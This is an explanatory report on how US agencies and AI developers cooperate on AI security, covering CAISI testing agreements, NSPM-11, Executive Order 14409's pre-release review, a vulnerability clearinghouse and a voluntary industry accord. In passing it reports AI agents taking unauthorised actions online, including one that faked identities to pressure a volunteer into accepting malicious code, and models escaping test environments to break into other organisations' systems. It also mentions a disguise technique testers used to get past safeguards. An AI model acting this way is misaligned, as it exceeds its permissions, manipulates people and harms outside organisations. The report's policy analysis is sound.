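# Why government partnerships with AI developers on security are hard to regulate

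## How governments and AI developers came to work together on security

Governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now test those systems together. Government specialists get access to a new model, often before the public does, and check whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Governments and developers also warn each other about hackers and spies, and in the United States they have begun to choose together which organisations may use a powerful model early. Nearly all of this is voluntary, and much of it is secret. Most of it happens in the United States, because most of the developers are there.

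### Models, tests and secrets

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers or labs. Their leading models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service, so the developer can turn a customer away or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People often call these models "open source", although the weights do not necessarily come with the code and data used to produce them (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

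An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are whatever a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or adding a classifier, a second AI system that identifies worrying conversations so that the developer can block them. A tester who sees only the finished product can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a request lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it behind a safeguard. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an unusual form of access that can help with this problem. The company gave American and British government testers versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully guarded.

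Some tests also require classified information, which a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. For example, an examiner has to know the right answer to a question about a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

### Who does what

The US government's main civilian centre for testing AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the latest change came after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre is the developers' main point of contact in government.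 According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which sits awkwardly with the neutrality one might want from an examiner. The centre has no permanent legal basis. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

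The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and works on cyber operations, handles the classified work. Since June 2026, its director has decided which models have hacking abilities strong enough to warrant a special review. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy among these agencies.

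In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) also covered the dispute. The June orders settled part of it in the NSA's favour.

Britain's main body for this work is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, often before release. NIST lists joint tests with the institute among CAISI's recent work. The institute sometimes publishes awkward results. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 of its test runs, using Anthropic and OpenAI models. Nextgov/FCW reported that one agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

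### Why each side needs the other

The need for governments and AI developers to work together is clearest with nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, because nuclear information is so sensitive that a company can hardly judge alone whether its model reveals too much. The agency and the department's laboratories know how to recognise a dangerous answer. With Anthropic, they built a classifier that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, and Anthropic now runs it on conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the earlier pilot tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test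 whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

Knowledge of this sort is spread across the government. The centre that is now CAISI set up a taskforce in November 2024 to pool it. The founding members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* were the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

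Agencies also hold threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking and how. A developer can see that an account is asking its model for help with a break-in, while an intelligence agency may know that the account belongs to a foreign military unit. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the security agencies to build partnerships around such exchanges. The memorandum also mentions joint attack exercises against AI systems, help with vetting a company's staff, and better protection for data centres.

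AI developers have the models and the people who know how those models behave, and the government has trouble matching either. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in a report that ABC17 News carried in May 2026 that CAISI lacks the technical staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not say which he meant or name the companies.

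### From required reports to voluntary tests

The first American attempt was partly compulsory. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses, to supply information on an ongoing basis, according to a later summary by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*.

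The government used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers to hand over the results of their safety tests. It began to put the requirement into effect in January 2024. But Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the companies did not yet have to meet a common standard, although they had committed to certain categories of test. Officials would therefore have struggled to compare results that each company had produced in its own way.

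The government also tried a more cooperative approach. The 2023 order led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

On January 20, 2025, the day of his inauguration, Trump revoked the 2023 order that had made the reports compulsory. The voluntary agreements continued under the new administration.

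In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which suggested a sharper break than the one that followed. The centre went on testing models for much the same dangers. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes an apparent shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack.

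On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own systems first, and it discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

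Anthropic chose who got Mythos. The 2023 reporting duty, which might have covered such a model, had ended more than a year earlier. This understandably worried people in Washington, whatever they thought of the company's judgement. Still, Mythos probably sped up a change that had already begun. One of two unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models for government use was already being developed before Mythos was released.

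In early May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments. It had also just lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that this connection troubled White House officials. CAISI has little protection from such disruptions because no statute establishes it.

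On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of cyber capability and a voluntary review before release. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that by early July the administration had also gone beyond voluntary measures, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

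### What it would take to regulate this

Regulation needs a known rule, someone independent who can check compliance, and a consequence for breaking the rule. In restaurant inspections, for example, the hygiene code is public, the inspector does not own the restaurant, and the authorities can close the kitchen.

The 2023 order set a public computing threshold, and a White House spokesperson had said the mandate would be enforceable. Its weakness was that it relied on tests the companies ran themselves. The 2024 agreements improved on this by letting government staff examine the models directly, but developers could decline to sign, and the agreements did not provide for making the findings public. Under the June order, the threshold that brings a model under review is classified, and the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules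 out reading the review as authority for any compulsory licence.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, approves of this arrangement. He argued in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the process of making it. He prefers a flexible structure in which the government and the companies exchange information and respond quickly. This is a fair objection to writing a test score or a quantity of computing into law. It is a much weaker objection to the other two requirements, an inspector's right of access and a penalty for misleading the inspector, because they do not go out of date when a new model appears.

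The harder problem is that outsiders lack the information to check whether a developer should have submitted a model for review, and whether the review was any good. They would need the threshold and the government's test results, which the agencies hold, and detailed knowledge of the model, which the developer holds. Outsiders therefore depend on the same parties they would be checking. Even a developer may not learn how the government rated its model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained in Breaking Defense (2026).

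Neither party has much reason to be open, because developers have trade secrets to protect and agencies have sources and methods. Agencies are also customers, and one that wants a model for its own operations is poorly placed to inspect it independently. The NSA, for example, has been testing versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks and for their ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

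Little information has reached the public since June. The White House completed its rules for the voluntary review in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still asked which models the rules covered and who was allowed to read them. Reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings prompted the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, though the centre has since posted assessments of Chinese models.

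In December 2026, news reports claimed that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. According to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency announced that same week that it was working with AI companies against foreign spying, but did not say whether it had made the request. If it did, only the agency and the companies know what it asked for and who agreed, which makes such arrangements hard to regulate.

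## What the agreements say and what each side shares

American agencies and AI developers cooperate on security mainly through four publicly known arrangements. Companies sign testing agreements with CAISI. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered security partnerships between companies and the military and intelligence agencies, and in Executive Order 14409 he ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws. In September 2026 he signed an accord with six company leaders about how they should oversee their own models.

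Companies contribute very different things under these arrangements. Those that test with CAISI may give the government a version of a model that customers will never use, while those that signed the accord mostly promised to check themselves more carefully.

### The testing agreements

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. A spokesperson told Axios that the two oldest, with OpenAI and Anthropic, now "reflect updated MOUs". Parties usually sign an MOU, or memorandum of understanding, to record what they intend to do together without taking on the obligations of a contract. A court would look at the wording of an agreement, rather than its label, to decide whether it is binding, but NIST announced these agreements without publishing their text.

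Outsiders have to rely on official descriptions of the agreements, such as NIST's five-paragraph press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for access to models before and after release, joint research, and testing in classified settings.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which help testers decide what to examine next. If a model without safeguards can write code for breaking into a hospital's network, the public's protection depends on the safeguards, so testers know to attack those next. A weak safeguard matters much less if the model can't write such code in the first place.

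An unguarded copy is also among the most dangerous things a developer owns, so sharing one takes some trust. The word "frequently" allows for exceptions, and NIST did not identify the developers or models involved, or say whether testers receive the weights or only a private connection to the company's servers. An agency with the weights could keep testing after a dispute with the company, but it would have to protect them from theft. If the agency has only a connection, the company can end the test at any time.

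When test questions are classified, the agency can't send them through a commercial service where engineers without clearances might read the logs. The model has to run somewhere the government trusts. Even then, the agency may be free to tell the company that its model failed but not which question it failed on, which gives the company's engineers little help in fixing the problem.

When a company signs with CAISI, evaluators from across the government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through CAISI's interagency taskforce, TRAINS, whose founding members included the NSA. NIST says the resulting exchange of information has two purposes. It supports "voluntary product improvements" by the companies, and it gives the government a clear view of what AI can do and how international competition stands. The second purpose is closer to intelligence work than to product safety,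 so a company might reasonably want to know which purpose a given test serves.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* describes all 40 as "pre-deployment", but NIST's wording seems to include assessments after release as well. The figure shows that the agreements are in use, but it is a poor guide to how many models the centre has examined, because one model might go through separate tests for hacking and biology. NIST also did not say how many evaluations found a serious problem or led a company to change something.

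More detail may be slow to arrive. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the same report, *AP sources* (2026), added that a White House office had recently begun informally receiving the staff's reports. This bears on the centre's independence and gives developers a reason to ask who now sees their results.

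### How the nuclear classifier got around two kinds of secret

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration shows how two parties can share useful knowledge when neither can show the other its raw material. This restriction meant they could not build their classifier in the obvious way, by collecting real conversations and having weapons experts label them.

The nuclear weapons agency could not share the technical details its experts look for because they are classified, and a full list of dangerous answers would itself be dangerous. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the agency because the users had not agreed to that.

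The agency's staff spent about a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators (signs that a conversation is heading towards weapons development) at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It generated hundreds of artificial prompts to use instead of real conversations, some harmful and some innocent, and checked whether the classifier sorted them correctly. The two sides used the results to refine the classifier.

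The classifier was 96% accurate overall. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Missing about one harmful prompt in twenty is a decent result for one layer of protection among several.

The absence of false alarms is harder to interpret, because dangerous conversations are far rarer in real life than in a test set. If 100 in a million conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, a classifier that catches 94.8% of the dangerous ones would find about 95. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and more than nine in ten of its warnings would be mistaken. A test with a few hundred prompts can't rule out an error rate that small. Anthropic did see false alarms once the classifier was running on Claude's traffic, when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons.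 It cleared those conversations by reviewing flagged conversations together rather than one at a time.

This was a sensible way to work around the two secrets. The government shared its knowledge with Anthropic as a list of indicators, and users' conversations stayed with the company. But outsiders can't check much of this arrangement. They can't judge the quality of the list without seeing the indicators, and Anthropic both built the classifier and produced the prompts for testing it. Neither side has announced any obligation on Anthropic to keep the classifier running.

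### Partnerships against spies and thieves

In the testing agreements, the company gives the government the most valuable item shared, the model. The partnerships under NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, are meant to have the government share more with companies. Section 4(c) gave the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The work goes through the NSA's AI Security Center.

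The purpose is to protect American AI from theft, including what the memorandum calls "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, someone sends a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. The developer may notice thousands of accounts asking unusually similar questions, but it may need an intelligence agency's help to find out who controls them.

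Trump gave the agencies a menu of possible activities, and what each side would have to reveal varies a good deal:

- Sharing threat intelligence gives companies warnings about attackers. It's only useful if the agency can say enough to act on without exposing how it found out.
- In joint red-team exercises, people play the attacker against an AI system. The company learns where it is weak, and so does the agency.
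- Help with personnel vetting presumably requires a company to pass on details about its staff or job applicants, and the government to return some kind of judgement on them.
- Work on data centres covers physical as well as digital security, so government specialists may learn how a company lays out and guards its most valuable buildings.

The options also include joint research that companies could not do alone and technical support similar to what the government gives military contractors. The order lists all of these after the words "may include", so an agency can carry it out without offering any particular one. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the word "willing", which matters because no company has to take part. Companies also have no right to take part, even though a small developer with a promising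 model and poor security might need the help most.

Section 4(c) has no terms on how either side must protect what it learns, but the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 does set such terms for models that companies submit to the 30-day review. Those terms cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Individual partnership agreements may well have similar clauses, but the agencies have not published any. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the agencies' own instructions are secret.

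Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump told the agencies to set up exchanges for sharing AI data and models for common missions. A developer that lends a model for a security exercise would want written limits on use that keep the model out of these exchanges.

A developer could lose the government as a customer but continue to supply it with information. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year for purposes such as testing or threat-intelligence sharing.

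### The clearinghouse for software flaws

A model like Mythos can find software flaws much faster than people can repair them. If several companies use such models to check the same web browser, its engineers receive the same report many times, while nobody checks the program that runs a small town's water supply. To address this problem, Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days, until July 2, 2026, to form a clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure.

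The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, so that companies don't duplicate each other's work. It finds flaws and confirms that reported ones are real, so that engineers don't waste time on a model's mistakes. Then it helps decide which repairs are most urgent and gets the patches to the people who need them. If the flaw is in software that rural hospitals use, a company might report it, a hospital might explain how it runs the program, and the government might add that a criminal group is already exploiting the flaw.

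Banks were among the first to worry about Mythos, which may be why the Treasury is leading this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, had met Wall Street executives about it. According to PYMNTS, they told the banks to take the model seriously and use it to find weaknesses in their own defences. The order has the Treasury consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

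The NSA's role is the most awkward because the agency both attacks and defends computer systems, and a list of confirmed flaws is equally useful for both until a patch is ready. Section 2(d) does not refer to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's separate procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it knows about. It also does not bar agencies from using flaws that companies submit, or set a deadline for telling the software's maker. The agencies may have settled these points in their operating rules. If they haven't, an agency could use a flaw in an attack without the knowledge of the company that reported it for repair.

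Little compels the organisations that need to fix the flaws to do so, either. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the order tells it to do so as part of the same effort to strengthen cyber defences. But the order gives CISA no new power to make a private hospital install a patch. At a hospital with two overworked IT staff, the lack of that power may matter more than how quickly an AI model found the flaw.

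### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump posted the two-page document, including the signatures, on Truth Social, so its terms are, unusually, public.

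*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't break into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

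The language about break-ins was there because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

Banks use a similar layered design, with risk controls, internal checks, auditors and a board committee. But a bank also has a government supervisor who can read the audit reports and impose penalties. The accord's four layers end at the board, whose directors receive the reports and owe their duties to the company. No layer requires anyone to send the reports to CAISI, Congress or the public. The accord has the most public wording of the four arrangements, but it would perhaps produce the least information.

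The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not announce any powers for them. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the same day's event, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

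Trump offered a practical defence, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Outside inspection is hard, but CAISI's testers were already doing some of it, and the accord relies on outside auditors being able to do it.

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and it may turn out to be one. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Jia's view is more convincing, at least until the oversight committee exists. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The companies' record on the voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2023 was uneven, and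 especially poor on protecting model weights. Internal controls offer little protection if executives can overrule them before a launch, and Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The accord and the testing agreements don't cover the same companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but NIST did not list either among CAISI's testing partners in May.

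### The arrangements side by side

| | CAISI testing agreements | NSPM-11 partnerships | Vulnerability clearinghouse | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | CAISI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Defense and Energy departments, Director of National Intelligence and NSA, with "willing" companies | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, with AI companies and infrastructure operators | Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
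| Legal basis | Voluntary memorandums of understanding | Presidential memorandum, section 4(c) | Executive Order 14409, section 2(d) | A signed promise, with no new legal requirement |
| What companies give | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Probably signs of attack, access for exercises and staff details | Probably software flaws and scanning plans | Commitments to controls, audits and board oversight |
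| What the government gives | Findings and expert feedback | Possibly threat intelligence, vetting help and security support | Confirmation of flaws, repair priorities and help with patches | Nothing specific |
| Protection for shared information | Terms unknown; classified testing possible | No terms in section 4(c) | No terms in section 2(d) | No duty to share audit reports with the government |
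| Public text | No, only official descriptions | Memorandum public, annex classified | Order public | Yes |
| Who could enforce it against a company | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Nobody, under the memorandum | Nobody, under the order | Nobody yet; Trump promised an overseer |

One qualification to the bottom row is that the president can enforce NSPM-11 and the executive order against his own agencies, since he can dismiss the people who run them. Agency heads must therefore form partnerships, but companies don't have to join them.

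### What a memorandum of understanding leaves out

The most obvious omission from the agreements is a penalty. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model for testing but withholds a stronger one planned for release a month later. If its staff knowingly lied about this, they could face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements. If they never mentioned the stronger model, they may not have broken any rule. CAISI could end the agreement, but it would then lose access to the company's models, which would probably hurt the centre more than the company.

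There is a good argument for leaving penalties out, but it applies mainly to penalties for what the tests reveal. Developers now lend the government versions of unreleased models without safeguards, and they might share far less if every finding could lead to a fine. Their lawyers would review each request and hand over the minimum, so a badly designed mandate could easily leave testers with less than they have today. A rule could leave bad results unpunished and still penalise a company for hiding a model from the testers. Aviation regulators make roughly this distinction when they protect pilots who report their own honest mistakes.

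As far as the public knows, the agreements give no rights to people outside them. NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409 both end with a clause saying that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or anyone else. Presidents put this clause in most such documents, so it isn't a sign of bad faith here. But it means that an engineer who lost a job because of a vetting error could not sue on the basis of the memorandum, and a hospital could not rely on the order if the clearinghouse failed to act on a flaw that criminals then used.

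These people still have whatever rights other laws give them. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a state law against computer fraud and argue that OpenAI can't use its models' autonomy as an excuse. In such a case, it would help to know whether government testers had warned the company beforehand, but nothing in the published descriptions of the testing agreements entitles a plaintiff to find out.

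The last and probably most serious omission is a duty to act on what the tests find. If CAISI discovered, a week before a launch, that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the company might fix the problem, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST calls the improvements that follow from testing "voluntary", which suggests the choice is the company's. CAISI has no announced duty to warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

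Companies sometimes respond well to what government testers find. Anthropic said in 2025 that American and British testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that they got past Claude's safeguards, and that it had redesigned the underlying protections instead of just blocking that technique. This is encouraging, but companies have good reason to publicise the cases in which they listened. Acting on a finding is harder when it would mean giving up an important launch while competitors carry on, and the testing agreements include no known way to compel a developer to do so. The US government used a separate Commerce Department order to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

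## How a model is reviewed before release and who gets early access

A developer that tests its models with CAISI can still launch them when it likes. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 formally keeps that freedom, but it adds a series of steps for models with strong hacking abilities. It also involves the NSA and a chosen group of customers in the weeks before a launch. The order is public, but officials kept the detailed rules they wrote under it private, so outsiders know those rules mostly from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

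### The steps in the order

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model, and its engineers notice that it is very good at breaking into computer systems. The Federal Register text provides for roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". It can ask while the model is still under development, and it can also choose not to ask.
2. The model takes a classified test of its cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the test together and consult White House advisers and NIST.
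3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, the organisations that will get the model early.
6. The developer releases the model to those partners, and later to everyone else if it wants to.

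The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch, and Trump set no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. If the government gets a model on September 1 and the partners get it on October 1, ordinary customers might get it a week later or in late December. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could apparently offer the government three days and still be taking part.

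The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a biological virus would fall outside the order's definition, although CAISI might well test it under its own agreement with the developer.

Section 3 includes no procedure for a model that does badly in testing. Like the CAISI agreements, it gives testers no power to postpone a launch. Trump ruled that out explicitly by stating that nothing in the section authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can claim to be doing under section 3. It doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two Anthropic models.

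An earlier draft of the order seems to have been tougher than the signed version, which sets a voluntary period of 30 days. In May, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed an Axios report that the government might demand new frontier models 90 days before public release. The Pentagon could have used that time to secure its systems and warn other organisations about flaws. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the draft made the review mandatory, and Trump scrapped a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

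The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because the 90 days ran up to the public release, while the 30 days run up to the release to partners. If partners then have the model for two months before the public does, the public waits as long as it would have under the draft. If The Next Web is right that the arrangement went from compulsory to voluntary, that change matters more than the shorter period.

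Developers also have to consider what information they would disclose by taking part. The Congressional Research Service expects them to work more closely with the agencies on security, but also to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own attack tests found. Federal systems would then hold sensitive details about several companies' best models, which would make those systems an attractive target for spies.

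### What is reported of the August framework

Officials had until August 1 to turn these steps into working rules. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but described none of its contents. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), came out the next day and relies on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings about the rules. The middle column below comes from the order, and the right-hand column comes from anonymous sources.

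| | Official: the June order | Reported: the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention in section 3 | Left out, with a statement that nothing restricts them once released |
| When to submit | While the model is under development | As close to public release as possible |
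| Who reviews | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices |
| Protection of the model | "Appropriate" safeguards, without details | High-security environments and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Employees' access | No mention | Limited during the 30 days |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

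The reported definition is broader than the order's in one respect, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. It is also vaguer. According to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. A company whose new model would have led the field six months ago can't tell from those words whether the rules apply to it. Perhaps the NSA's classified threshold settles this in practice, but the company would have to ask whether its model meets that threshold.

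If companies follow the advice to submit models late, testers get something close to what customers will use, including the finished safeguards, so their results should still hold at launch. But if they find a problem that stems from the model's training, the company has at most a few weeks to deal with it and has probably already scheduled the launch event. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs, but the results might not apply to the final model.

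The limit on employees could be the most demanding part of the framework or mean very little, depending on which copies of a model it covers. Axios reported only that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff. Developers commonly use unreleased models internally, for instance to write code, so a month without the newest one would be a real sacrifice. The security argument for such a limit is decent. Nolan points out that earlier governance proposals often overlooked internal use, and that an unreleased model played a part in the OpenAI agents' hacks that summer. On another reading, the limit applies only to the copy in the government's secure environment. Engineers could then keep using their own copies, and the rule would protect the government's copy from tampering without restricting internal use.

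According to Nolan, the companies at the August 4 meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Semafor had reported that morning that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the best guide to how it works is the similar review that one model went through a few weeks earlier.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June, when the order existed but the framework didn't. The company and the government had to improvise.

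On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). In Techopedia's blunter account, Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to know the safeguards were adequate.

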